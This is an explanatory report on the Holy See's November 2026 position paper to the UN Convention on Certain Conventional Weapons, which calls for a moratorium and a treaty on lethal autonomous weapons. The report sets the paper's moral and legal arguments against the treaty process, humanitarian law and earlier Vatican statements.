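# The Holy See's November 2026 paper to the UN weapons conference on autonomous weapons

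## Background: the Holy See, the weapons convention and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which bans or restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. On 19 November 2026 the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, submitted a position paper to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference. The paper calls for a moratorium on autonomous weapons and a binding treaty.

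### The Holy See as a treaty party

The Holy See consists of the Pope and the offices through which he governs the Church. International law treats it as a legal person, and it signs treaties, exchanges ambassadors and sits at conferences in its own name. Vatican City State is a separate entity, a territory of less than half a square kilometre in Rome created by a 1929 treaty with Italy. The Holy See had ambassadors long before then, including during the almost six decades when it governed no territory. It acts on Vatican City State's behalf for some treaties, and Vatican City State lists the 2016 accession to the UN Convention against Corruption as one of these.

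The Holy See is a permanent observer at the United Nations in New York, where it may speak in the General Assembly but not vote. It is a full party to the Convention, however, which it joined in July 1997. It ratified the treaty banning anti-personnel mines in February 1998 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in May 1999. *Holy See Ratifies the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1999), a notice from the OPCW, which oversees that treaty, counted it as the 122nd State Party. None of these treaties required it to disarm. The Holy See has no soldiers apart from the Swiss Guard, who protect the Pope, and the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Holy See* page records that it reported no stockpile of mines. Nobody can accuse it of protecting its own arsenal when it speaks about weapons, but it would also give up no military capability under the rules it proposes.

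The Holy See has no army, but it has the same procedural rights as any other party to the convention. It can take the floor, submit working papers, propose wording, and join or withhold consensus. Organisations that are not parties can submit papers too. The 2026 papers on autonomous weapons listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, include one from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the neutral humanitarian organisation at the origin of the Geneva Conventions, and one from a group called the Human Flag Association. Only parties can block a decision, and formally the Holy See can do so as effectively as Russia or the United States. But a veto is useful mainly for preventing action, so a party that wants a treaty has to persuade the others.

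### How the Convention works

The 1980 treaty is a framework. Its main text holds general provisions, and the actual bans and restrictions sit in protocols, each on one kind of weapon. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols and may leave the rest, so the number of parties varies from one protocol to the next. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* counted 128 parties to the Convention itself in March 2025, with these numbers for the protocols:

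| Protocol | Subject | Parties |
|---|---|---|
| I (1980) | Weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect | 121 |
| II (1980) | Mines and booby traps | 96 |
| II as amended (1996) | Stricter rules on mines and booby traps | 107 |
| III (1980) | Incendiary weapons | 117 |
| IV (1995) | Blinding laser weapons | 111 |
| V (2003) | Explosive remnants of war | 99 |

New rules on autonomous weapons could become a sixth protocol to the Convention. The parties decide by consensus, which in practice means that the chair presents a text and it passes without a vote if no delegation objects. This process has produced results, above all Protocol IV, which banned blinding lasers before any army had fielded them. The parties also tightened their rules on landmines in 1996, but most states found the result too weak, and in 1997 a large group of them wrote a complete ban on anti-personnel mines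 outside the Convention.

The case for consensus is that it keeps the main military powers in the talks, since a treaty without them would bind only governments already willing to hold back. But it also lets one government block everyone else. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes Russia doing this twice in one week at the November 2026 conference, first over the agenda and then over the word "negotiate". The meeting ended with an agreement to keep talking but no mandate to negotiate a treaty. Months earlier, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the preceding expert talks, had warned that without agreement some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty elsewhere, as reported in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026).

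At Review Conferences, held about every five years, the parties examine the whole Convention and can open new negotiations. The fifth, in 2016, set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, which diplomats call LAWS. The sixth met in December 2021 and the seventh opened on 16 November 2026. The expert group can only make recommendations. According to the automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, which the UN published as *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to work on a "set of elements" for a possible instrument, and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its mandate left open whether that instrument would be binding.

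### What makes a weapon autonomous

Any attack involves detecting something, selecting it as a target and applying force to it. Under the usual definitions, an autonomous weapon is one that does the selecting itself. Sari (2026) quotes the US Defense Department's directive, under which an autonomous weapon "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" ("engage" means attack). The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) uses nearly the same wording and also explains the mechanism. Sensors measure heat, shape, speed, weight or radio signals. Software or a simple fuse compares the reading with a stored "target profile", and a match triggers the strike, so the person who activates the weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. Artificial intelligence may do the comparing, but the definition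 does not require it.

How much remains open at that moment varies greatly between weapons. With some drones, the pilot picks out a particular tank on a screen and locks on, and software then steers the last few seconds of flight. A person has chosen the target, so the ICRC does not count this kind of lock-on as autonomy in the relevant sense.

A missile-defence gun in automatic mode falls under the definition. Sari explains that the American Phalanx, in service on warships since 1980, searches for targets, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target, all without operator input during the engagement. Its range of possible targets is narrow, however, because it fires at fast incoming objects close to the ship. Guns of this type also normally have a human supervisor who can break off the attack.

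A landmine is much cruder, and its effects depend more on chance. The soldier who lays it chooses where it goes but not whom it hits or when, and a child can set off a pressure fuse as easily as an infantryman can. For that reason, the ICRC calls mines rudimentary autonomous weapons.

Loitering munitions that search for a type of target leave all three questions open, within limits of fuel and range. Such a munition circles over an area until its sensors detect a target, such as the emissions of an air-defence radar, and then dives on the source. The weapon selects the specific object within a category the user has chosen. Owuamanam (2026), writing on the ICRC's blog, cites a reported attack by a loitering munition on retreating fighters in Libya in 2020 as the point at which targeting extended to people. The UN panel report behind the story described what the munitions could do but documented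 no individual strike, so the evidence is weaker than the retelling suggests.

The expert group discussed where to draw the line between lock-on drones and searching munitions until its last day. According to a United Nations transcript of that day's session, In den Bosch said that a weapon falls outside the definition if the people planning the attack have themselves determined the group of targets, such as one particular enemy formation. It falls inside if they have named only a class of targets and the system works out which objects in that class to attack. In den Bosch added that the deciding factor is what the system can do, whatever its designers intended. A drone with a working search mode would therefore count even if its makers regarded steering as its main job.

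Decision-support systems are a separate category of software that analyses data and proposes or ranks targets for people, who then decide whether to attack. *Target Selection by Machines*, from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the US military academy, treats target selection as the dividing line, because a decision-support tool informs a human choice while an autonomous weapon makes that choice unnecessary. This distinction is clear in law but can be hard to draw in practice. An officer who approves a proposed target after a few seconds has formally decided, but may have done little more than trust the software, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. A treaty that covered only autonomous weapons would not regulate the software that officer used.

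### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

International humanitarian law, which regulates how wars are fought, applies to all weapons, including new ones. Nearly all the arguments about autonomous weapons concern three of its rules. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Under the rule of proportionality, they may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Under the rule of precaution, they must do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the facts turn out to be different from what they believed.

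Suppose a commander learns that an enemy unit has requisitioned a city bus to carry thirty soldiers to the front. A bus is normally a civilian object and becomes a military objective only through its use. Under the principle of distinction, the commander must therefore establish that soldiers are now aboard and that destroying the bus now would bring a definite advantage. If there is doubt, the commander must presume the bus is civilian.

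If a commander plans a missile strike on a bus carrying thirty soldiers along a road that passes a market, proportionality requires the commander to estimate how many shoppers the blast would probably kill or injure, and to judge whether stopping the soldiers justifies that harm. There is no formula for weighing one against the other. Precaution requires the commander to ask whether a surveillance drone can confirm who is on board, whether the strike can wait until the bus has passed the market, and whether a smaller warhead would be enough. If the soldiers get off and families get on before the missile arrives, the crew must divert it if they can.

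If the same commander instead launches a loitering munition that searches for buses, the commander must make all these judgements at launch, for every bus that might cross the area in the next few hours. The ICRC concludes that users must ensure the lawfulness of "any and all possible strikes" over the whole area and period of operation. That conclusion depends partly on its view that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins at activation, since no person makes a judgement after that. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack starts and whether several strikes can form a single attack.

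The difficulty is smaller for some targets. A tank, a warship or a military radar is a military objective by its nature, and usually remains one from the weapon's launch to its impact. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon tuned to the sonar signature and movement of an enemy submarine, which is unlikely to misidentify a merchant ship as its target. It contrasts this with a weapon designed to find utility trucks carrying soldiers, which may detect similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

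The difficulty is greater when the target is a person. A soldier who is surrendering, unconscious or badly wounded is no longer a lawful target, and whether a soldier is a lawful target can change within seconds. To a sensor, someone laying down a rifle can look much like someone about to raise it. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because some states read it as surrender and others as a request to talk. The ICRC therefore finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law. That judgement concerns machines that work from generalised profiles, and better sensors could weaken it. Russia's delegate already argued the opposite at the September preparatory meeting, saying that autonomous weapons can bring big advantages under humanitarian law and that there is no convincing case for additional bans.

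### Human control and the two-tier approach

Russia's delegate also called human control an important element of compliance with the law. Nearly everyone in Geneva agrees, but there is much less agreement on what control involves. In general terms, it means that people understand what a weapon will do, judge whether its use is lawful and can stop it. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of December 2025, included the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures to secure it. Under these measures, a person within a responsible chain of command assesses the legal obligations, and users limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The system cannot significantly change its own mission through learning in the field, and either someone can deactivate it in time or it disables itself.

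Nothing in that list requires a person to be involved at the moment of the strike, so control in this sense can consist entirely of limits that people set beforehand. Several governments want to keep it that way. On the day the group finished, Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control do not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia would let each state decide what forms control takes. Austria told the preparatory meeting that humans must always remain in control, and objected to allowing many different national interpretations. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, prefers the term "meaningful human control". It considers an adequate understanding of a system's effects a key component of that control, which would rule out software whose behaviour its own users cannot explain.

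The two-tier approach, the most widely discussed plan for rules on autonomous weapons, would ban some of them outright and regulate the rest. The ICRC has proposed a detailed version, though one of its officials stressed that it does not want to ban them all (Al-Monitor, 2026). It would prohibit weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and weapons that target people directly. Users could send other autonomous weapons only against military objectives by nature, only where no civilians are present, and only for a restricted time, area and number of strikes. A person would supervise the weapon and be able to intervene as far as feasible. Where that is not feasible, the weapon would have to destroy or neutralise itself.

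The expert group's text has the same structure but prohibits much less. The December 2025 draft prohibited autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, all of which existing law already forbids. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a response to the draft report of July 2026, called the group's elements a sufficient basis for negotiations but named two serious gaps: the draft did not ban weapons that target people, and negotiators had removed the restriction of targets to military objectives by nature.

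Those two provisions account for much of what a new treaty would add. Le Poidevin reported that the United States and Russia oppose a binding instrument because they consider existing law sufficient. That objection would have some force against a treaty that only restated existing law. It is weaker against the ICRC's version, which would forbid things that current law leaves to a commander's judgement. A government can thus support "two tiers" without saying whether a weapon may ever select a person as its target.

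## The position paper of 19 November 2026

The Holy See's paper is dated 19 November 2026 and has the UN document symbol CCW/CONF.VII/WP.10. The Review Conference closed the following day, so the paper probably came too late to change much in the conference's text. The paper states what the Holy See believes about autonomous weapons and what it wants governments to do about them. A Catholic Culture news note of 21 November, *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, lists the paper's four parts: an introduction, a part on human dignity, one on "effective and self-aware human agency", and a closing part on the way forward.

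Catholic news outlets quoted the paper over the next few days, and the wording below comes from their reports. Daniel Payne's *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026), in Catholic World Report, has the most quotations in English. *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026), from the Spanish site InfoVaticana, is the clearest on the demands. *Stolica Apostolska podkreśla* (2026), from the Polish site PCh24.pl, summarises the argument in the order of the four headings. The outlets rarely say which part of the paper a quoted sentence comes from, but most of the sentences fit one heading by subject.

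### The two headline claims

According to Payne's story, the Holy See wrote that a new kind of weapon has "profoundly altered the nature of warfare", but it is unclear which kind. The summary line above the story refers to weapons deployed with artificial intelligence, while the body refers to autonomous weaponry. Only the words about altering warfare are in quotation marks, so both subjects may be the journalist's paraphrase. Some military tools use AI without being autonomous weapons, such as software that ranks targets for officers or a drone that steers itself onto a tank its pilot has picked. Proof that such tools have changed war would support the claim about weapons that use AI, but would not settle the claim about autonomous weapons.

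Either version is a factual claim about something that has already happened. Payne's story pairs it with the statement that AI has made war "faster and more impersonal", in part by "reducing victims to data". "Impersonal" is partly a description and partly a judgement, but speed is fairly easy to measure, for example as the time between spotting a target and hitting it, or the number of targets an army strikes in a day.

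"Nature" is also a strong word to use about war. Military theorists who follow Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian general, usually hold that war's nature, organised violence for political ends, stays the same while its character changes with each generation's weapons. They could accept everything the Holy See writes about speed and data and still reject the sentence. The Holy See presumably means something else, that until now one human being has always decided to kill another.

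The phrase "even more inhumane conduct" is harder to interpret because it appears in the headline of Payne's story, "Autonomous weapons lead to 'even more inhumane conduct' in war", but not in the body. The quoted words are the Holy See's, but the headline writer chose "lead to", which is a much bolder claim than "could lead to". Earlier Vatican language was conditional. The Catholic Register summarised an older statement as a warning that allowing fully automated lethal weapons "would make warfare even more inhumane".

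"Inhumane" can mean two things here. If it means more suffering and more dead civilians, the claim is factual, and testing it would require comparing attacks by autonomous weapons with similar attacks in which people chose the targets. American defenders of the technology expect that comparison to favour the machines. If it means that nobody judges a particular killing before it happens, the claim is close to true by definition, and casualty figures cannot refute it. The Holy See's other arguments give some support to each reading.

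None of the outlets reports the Holy See citing a study, a casualty figure or a named battle for either claim. The sources they mention are Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* (a papal letter on Church teaching, published in May 2026), earlier Vatican statements, humanitarian law and the expert group's final report. These are reasonable support for a moral position, but they do not establish that war has changed or that conduct has become worse, which would require evidence from the wars themselves.

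### The introduction: weapons ahead of the rules

According to PCh24.pl's summary, the Holy See begins by saying that battlefields have become places for testing ever more advanced and autonomous weapons. It fears that the development of these weapons may outpace legal and ethical safeguards and leave a "moral, legal and regulatory gap" with far-reaching consequences. In a related passage quoted in Payne's story, the Holy See writes that past wars have made humanity "more sensitive to the suffering of others", but that technology has advanced faster than people's ability to secure "adequate safeguards" for humanitarian principles.

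The remark about testing grounds is factual, and the Holy See has made it before. National Catholic Register's *Vatican Again Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots* reports that Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, the Holy See's envoy to the UN in Geneva, lamented in August 2024 that armies often test new weapons in real combat.

The United States and Russia see no legal gap, since humanitarian law already covers every weapon. But its general rules leave open how much a commander must know about the targets when switching on an autonomous weapon. The Holy See is one of many to call this a gap. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric used the same word in a joint appeal in August 2026. Silverman (2026), in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*, quotes their warning that the world is "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", by which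 they meant machines targeting humans autonomously.

### Human dignity: people as data

The part on dignity starts from the encyclical's teaching that nobody may reduce a person to data or to an algorithm's classification. An autonomous weapon does something like this when it matches sensor readings with a target profile and kills a person solely because they fit it.

The Holy See writes that machines "can make only calculations" and that moral judgement involves "conscience, personal responsibility and recognizing others as people". PCh24.pl prints nearly the same words from the encyclical, where Leo concludes from them that people must not entrust artificial systems with lethal or other irreversible decisions.

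This is a moral claim with a philosophical premise about what machines are. No finding about accuracy would refute it, since a machine that never hit the wrong person would still only be calculating. The argument is weakest when it moves from what the machine is to whether the attack is wrong. A commander who sends a weapon against enemy submarines in an empty stretch of sea has exercised conscience and taken responsibility before the launch, and can say that the machine only carries out the decision. To answer that, the Holy See has to hold that a general decision made in advance is not enough, and that someone must recognise the particular people who are about to die. That answer is persuasive for weapons that target individuals, but less so for weapons that target warships.

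The Holy See also makes the argument in legal terms. InfoVaticana reports that the paper describes distinction and proportionality as requiring "unique and irreplaceable human virtues" ("virtudes humanas únicas e irremplazables" in Spanish). This is somewhat persuasive for proportionality, which no formula can settle. The case is more mixed for distinction, since sensors may be good at telling a destroyer from a ferry, but recognising a surrender often depends on reading another person's intention.

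The Holy See also argues that militaries that hand lethal decisions to AI separate decision-makers from the "human cost of conflicts", and that war requires people to keep a "consciousness of the fragility and misery of human nature". Researchers could in principle test this psychological claim. An obvious reply is that soldiers have long killed from a distance. Artillery crews have fired at people they could not see for more than a century, and a drone pilot thousands of kilometres away may watch a target for days. An autonomous weapon differs in that the person who launches it does not know whom it will kill. If that makes commanders more willing to attack, the Holy See's point holds for a reason that has little to do with distance.

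### Human agency: control and the appearance of control

The Holy See writes that decisions about life and death "must remain under effective, self-aware and responsible human control", wording that comes from the encyclical. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes the original sentence, in which Leo writes that people cannot delegate the decision to use lethal force to "opaque or automated processes".

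"Self-aware" control probably means that the people in control know what they are deciding, since the Portuguese version of Payne's story has "consciente" and Leo used "informed" in the same position in an October address. On that reading, the formula requires that the person be able to affect the outcome, understand it, and answer for it afterwards. The published quotations do not specify when the person must exercise control, so Türkiye and Russia could accept all three adjectives and still maintain that limits programmed before launch satisfy them.

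In the rest of this part, as PCh24.pl summarises it, the Holy See says that technical support must stay subordinate to human judgement and that identifiable people must answer for the decisions. It adds that speed and effectiveness must not be the overriding criteria when a decision is irreversible. It also warns that relying too heavily on automated assessments can weaken independent judgement even where there is formal oversight.

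That warning describes automation bias, and it may be the easiest of the paper's factual claims to study. Researchers could give officers recommendations, some of them wrong, and measure how many mistakes the officers catch and how long they take. The warning is about decision-support systems, which are a different technology from the one the paper's demands cover.

Catholic Culture also quotes the paper's warning that "unforeseen interactions between algorithms of opposing factions" could set off a "rapid and uncontrollable escalation". For example, if two navies both have their defensive systems on automatic, one system might classify a drone's turn as the start of an attack and fire. The other navy's system would respond, and several exchanges could take place before an officer on either side understood the first one. Both systems may have worked as designed, because the escalation comes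 from their interaction, which neither side could test beforehand.

The Holy See writes "could" here, which makes this a claim about possibility that needs less proof than the statement that war has already changed. The chain also depends on both sides having authorized software to fire. If people must approve each shot, they have a chance to stop, though perhaps a small one if they have come to trust what their screens show.

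### The way forward: what the Holy See asks for

In its central demand, quoted by Catholic Culture, the Holy See repeats its "call for a moratorium on the development and use of LAWS". It also seeks a specific ban on LAWS that target people and on those whose use "can be expected to cause accidental human casualties".

According to InfoVaticana, states would begin the moratorium immediately, while they negotiate a binding treaty that bans the weapons in those two groups and regulates the remaining autonomous weapons. On this reading, the separate prohibition is needed because the moratorium would end when the treaty replaced it. The call for both would otherwise be slightly puzzling, since a moratorium on all autonomous weapons would already cover the ones that target people.

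The moratorium covers development and use, but the quoted wording does not mention possession, production or sale, all of which the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines prohibits. A government that already owned such munitions could store them, and arguably sell them, without breaking the pause. The outlets also report no time limit, no method of checking compliance and no list of affected weapons. Those gaps would matter because software can control a drone's search mode, so an army that had stopped using it could quickly switch it back on.

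The outlets report that the Holy See wants the remaining weapons regulated, but give no further details. The general design follows the two-tier approach.

InfoVaticana also reports that the Holy See revives its 2021 proposal for an International Organisation for Artificial Intelligence, which would supervise the development of these systems. This is the most ambitious proposal in the paper and, judging by the reports, the least developed. Such an organisation would answer one of the obvious objections to a moratorium, that nobody could tell who was observing it. The Convention has no inspectors. The OPCW carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but its inspectors can look for factories, stocks and traces of substances, while an AI inspectorate would need access to military software, which governments guard closely. A new organisation covering AI as a whole would also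 almost certainly need a separate treaty.

In the last part, the Holy See also ties its demands to a wider argument about peace, writing that peacekeeping and rebuilding after a war "also depend on how hostilities are conducted". Kant made a similar point in 1795, when he argued that states at war should avoid acts that would make mutual trust impossible once peace came. The Holy See's claim is plausible but hard to test, because survivors of any bombardment may find reconciliation difficult. Researchers would need years of work in comparable places to learn whether it is harder when no person chose the victim.

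PCh24.pl quotes Leo's appeal to "disarm" AI and explains that disarming a technology means accepting that people should hold back some of its possibilities, or put them under common limits, if they threaten human dignity and peace. InfoVaticana adds that the Holy See denies opposing progress. *Santa Sé pede à ONU proibição de armas autônomas com inteligência artificial* (Payne, 2026), the Portuguese version of the English story, includes the closing appeal for governments to show political will before it is too late.

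The paper's supporting arguments call for different measures. The argument from dignity supports a ban on weapons that target people. The danger of escalation is just as great between systems that shoot only at ships or missiles, so it supports the moratorium and strict rules for the weapons that a treaty would still allow. The concern that human judgement can weaken even under formal oversight supports rules on decision-support software, but none of the reported demands includes such rules.

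### What counts as an accidental casualty

The ban on weapons that target people is fairly clear, but a negotiator would have to settle several unclear points in the ban on weapons that can be expected to cause accidental casualties before that ban could go into a treaty.

A loitering munition that searches for air-defence radars might destroy a military radar and kill the soldiers operating it. It might destroy the radar and also kill a farmer walking past. Or it might mistake a weather radar for a military one and kill a meteorologist. The meteorologist's death is clearly an accident, while the soldiers' deaths are not accidents in any normal sense, although the weapon was aimed at their equipment. The farmer's death is what lawyers call incidental harm, a side effect of an attack on a lawful target, and the word "accidental" could include it or leave it out.

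Existing law forbids attacks that "may be expected to cause incidental loss of civilian life", in the words of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, but only if the loss would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The Holy See's formula is similar, but it has "accidental" in place of "incidental" and "human casualties" in place of civilian ones, and the quoted wording does not mention excess. If the clause covers expected incidental deaths, such as the farmer's, it removes the weighing of lives against military advantage for autonomous weapons, and a single expected civilian death would be enough to forbid one. That would bring the Holy See close to the ICRC's proposal that such weapons operate only where no civilians are present. If the clause covers only deaths caused by error, such as the meteorologist's, it is a rule about reliability, and states would have to agree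 on an acceptable error rate.

Read literally, "human casualties" includes an army's own troops and enemy soldiers whom the weapon hits by mistake. Humanitarian law does not protect combatants in this way, and few military powers would accept a rule that did.

The words "can be expected" also need a threshold. InfoVaticana paraphrases them more loosely, as covering systems that can cause victims by accident, and hardly any weapon would pass that test. The English suggests that someone must foresee the casualties, but it does not specify how likely they have to be. It also does not specify whether to count the risk over a single mission or over the weapon's whole service life, which matters because a small risk per mission becomes a near certainty over thousands of missions.

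The table applies a strict and a lenient reading to three weapons.

| Weapon | Does it target people? | Strict reading: any accidental death is possible | Lenient reading: accidental civilian deaths are likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's missile-defence gun on automatic, in open sea | No | Ban, since it might hit a friendly aircraft | No ban |
| Loitering munition that searches for military radars | No, though radars have crews | Ban | Ban only where civilians live or work nearby |
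| Loitering munition that searches for trucks | Disputable, since it aims at a vehicle that normally has a driver | Ban | Ban in most inhabited areas |

The strict reading would outlaw defences that navies have used since 1980. The Holy See probably does not intend this, because it foresees regulation for some autonomous weapons in the same paper. The problem with the lenient reading is that the same munition would be legal in a desert and illegal near a town, so the rule would restrict how armies use the weapon without banning it. The ICRC's proposal avoids this problem by keeping its bans separate from its limits on where users may send the remaining weapons.

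### From 2013 to 2021: a warning becomes a call for a treaty

The Holy See took up the subject before the Convention's expert meetings began. Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, then its representative in Geneva, addressed the treaty's annual meeting on 14 November 2013 (Tomasi, 2013, *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones*). He spoke again at the first expert meeting the following May, and Vatican Radio's *Archbishop Tomasi* (2014) contains the text of that address.

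Tomasi made earlier versions of both headline claims in those years. The Catholic Herald reported his warning that weapons which remove people from lethal decisions "may irreversibly alter the nature of warfare in a less humane direction". He added that they would in any case increase the dehumanisation of war, and predicted that they would spread widely. He also acknowledged that it was praiseworthy for a nation to want to keep its soldiers out of harm's way.

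The Holy See's demands were still vague in November 2014, when it asked the Convention's parties to reflect more deeply and "eventually" to decide on "the indispensable measures that are necessary". It warned that a purely military view would be "artificially reductive" and asked for a scientific, legal, cultural, economic, ethical and humanitarian one. Within two years it was calling for a ban. The Caritas in Veritate Foundation's collection of the Holy See's documents on the subject (2021) includes a paper on ethical questions from April 2015 and a working paper of 7 April 2016 titled "Elements Supporting the Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems".

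The Catholic Spirit's *Vatican official* reports that in November 2018 the Holy See urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons before they became reality. It argued that only precaution and prevention would bring a sound and lasting result. The same reasoning lay behind the early ban on blinding lasers, and it applies only while there is still something to prevent. By 2026 the Holy See was writing that warfare had already changed, and a pause in development and use fits that situation better than a purely preventive ban.

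In December 2021, at the Sixth Review Conference, the Holy See explicitly called for a binding instrument. Zengarini (2021), in *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots*, reported that it was disappointed by the expert group's minimal progress towards negotiations. It also wanted states to promote peaceful uses of AI for the common good. Its working paper for the conference was titled "Translating Ethical Concerns into a Normative and Operational Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems". The proposal for an international AI organisation dates from the same year. An organisation that promoted peaceful uses and supervised dangerous ones would have the same two tasks that the International Atomic Energy Agency has for nuclear technology.

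### Deadlines, Francis and the moratorium

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General called for a treaty by 2026, and the Holy See supported that date in its *Statement at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons*, delivered in New York the same year. On 22 May 2025 the Holy See again declared that it "strongly supports" a legally binding instrument prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons. The November 2026 paper came in the last weeks before the Secretary-General's deadline.

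The Holy See's argument about responsibility became sharper in March 2024. Vatican News' *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) reports that Archbishop Balestrero told the expert group that machines are "objects and not subjects" and cannot truly think, feel, decide or answer for what they do. In Vatican News' summary, he also asked the group to give priority to the "prohibition and regulation" of autonomous weapons, a pairing that resembles the two-tier demand of 2026.

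At the G7 summit in Italy in June 2024, Pope Francis called AI an "exciting and fearsome tool" and asked heads of government to ban the use of lethal autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch quotes his best-known sentence on the subject, "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." Francis also argued more generally that people would have no hope if they lost the power to decide about their own lives and had to depend on the choices of machines.

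Balestrero repeated the sentence about machines and killing when he called for a moratorium in August 2024. The demand was not new even then, since the National Catholic Register's headline included the word "again". In its statement that month, the Holy See quoted Francis on the need for "proper human control over the choices made by artificial intelligence programs". It also welcomed a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna as a sign of a growing "conscience publique" (public conscience).

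The French term has a legal history. Since 1899 the laws of war have contained the Martens Clause, under which the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still protect people in situations that no treaty covers. In *The Holy See's Position on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Mauri examines the Vatican's diplomatic statements and teaching through this clause. The clause could turn a moral objection into a legal one, since widespread revulsion at killing by machine would then matter in law. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can forbid a weapon by itself. The Holy See does not rely on it to do so and keeps asking for a treaty.

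Leo XIV, who became pope in May 2025, maintained this position. In December 2025 he said that AI weapons had worsened the tragedy of armed conflict, and he criticised political and military leaders for increasingly evading responsibility by letting machines make life-and-death decisions. In February 2026 the Holy See told the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's permanent forum in Geneva, that humanity had reached "a critical juncture". Crux, a Catholic news site, reported on the speech alongside a January memo from US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on speeding up the Pentagon's use of AI. According to Crux, the Holy See judged that the institutions states built after the Second World War to prevent catastrophe were now largely sidelined.

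### Leo XIV's appeal of 30 October 2026

Three weeks before the paper's date, Leo addressed a meeting at the Vatican on the future of AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *Pope Leo wants to disarm AI* that the organisers were the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body for bioethics, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Leo spoke about AI in general and raised weapons when discussing decisions that people must never hand to machines.

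Leo gave two examples of such decisions, a target list and a border-control database, and said that a person on either one risks becoming a mere data point. He then called for AI to be "disarmed" and encouraged the states about to meet in Geneva to take "concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons".

Two other passages help to explain the November paper. Leo rejected proposals to give AI systems rights or legal personhood, because they could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity". This applies Balestrero's 2024 argument to civil life. If a machine cannot answer for a death, treating it as a legal person would only help the humans behind it avoid answering for it. Leo also said that the world already knew many of the ethical principles and now needed effective international institutions, with shared standards, independent oversight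 and ways to challenge AI decisions. The revived plan for an international AI organisation follows naturally from this call for institutions.

The address also differs from the paper. Leo spoke without qualification of banning lethal autonomous weapons, as the Holy See had done in 2016 and 2025, while the paper proposes banning two groups of them and regulating the rest. A papal speech can be less exact than a diplomatic text, and Leo's phrase "steps toward banning" is compatible with either position. But the Holy See presented the narrower demand to governments in Geneva, and it is closer to what many of them already supported.

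### What was new in November 2026

The Holy See had made most of the paper's demands before. By 2016 it had asked for a ban, in 2021 it asked for a binding instrument and an AI organisation, and by 2024 it had asked for a moratorium. Catholic Culture presents even the paper's long sentence on the moratorium and the prohibition as a repetition.

According to InfoVaticana, the new element is the encyclical. Before 2026, the diplomats in Geneva could quote popes' speeches and messages, and now they also had a major teaching document on AI. That gives the position more weight among Catholics and makes it harder for a later envoy to soften, but it does little to persuade governments that reject the premises. The paper omits the encyclical's most contested remark on war. Gulf Today's *No AI algorithm can make war morally acceptable, says Pope Leo* (2026) reports that Leo called just war theory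 "outdated" in the encyclical. According to InfoVaticana, the paper is limited to humanitarian law and contains no challenge to a country's right to defend itself by force, which is sensible in a forum of states with armies.

The diplomatic situation had also changed by November 2026. The expert group had finished its report, and governments had a text to start from. Earlier appeals had been for governments to study the problem or begin talks, but the Holy See now argued that it was time to turn the accumulated knowledge into a concrete framework.

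Tomasi said that autonomous weapons "may" alter the nature of warfare, and the Holy See now writes that they already have. This change affects the argument more than any other, because the new claim has to be supported by examples from actual wars, which a warning did not need.

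## The encyclical behind the paper: why a machine may not decide to kill

The moral argument in the position paper comes from *Magnifica humanitas* ("Magnificent humanity"), Leo XIV's encyclical on artificial intelligence. Encyclicals are letters in which popes set out Church teaching, and are among the most significant documents a pope can issue, according to JURIST's *Pope Leo XIV urges regulation of AI weapons*. Leo signed this one, his first, on 15 May 2026, and the Vatican released it on 25 May. According to The Pillar's *‘Magnifica humanitas’*, the signing date was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, the encyclical that began modern Catholic social teaching in the industrial age.

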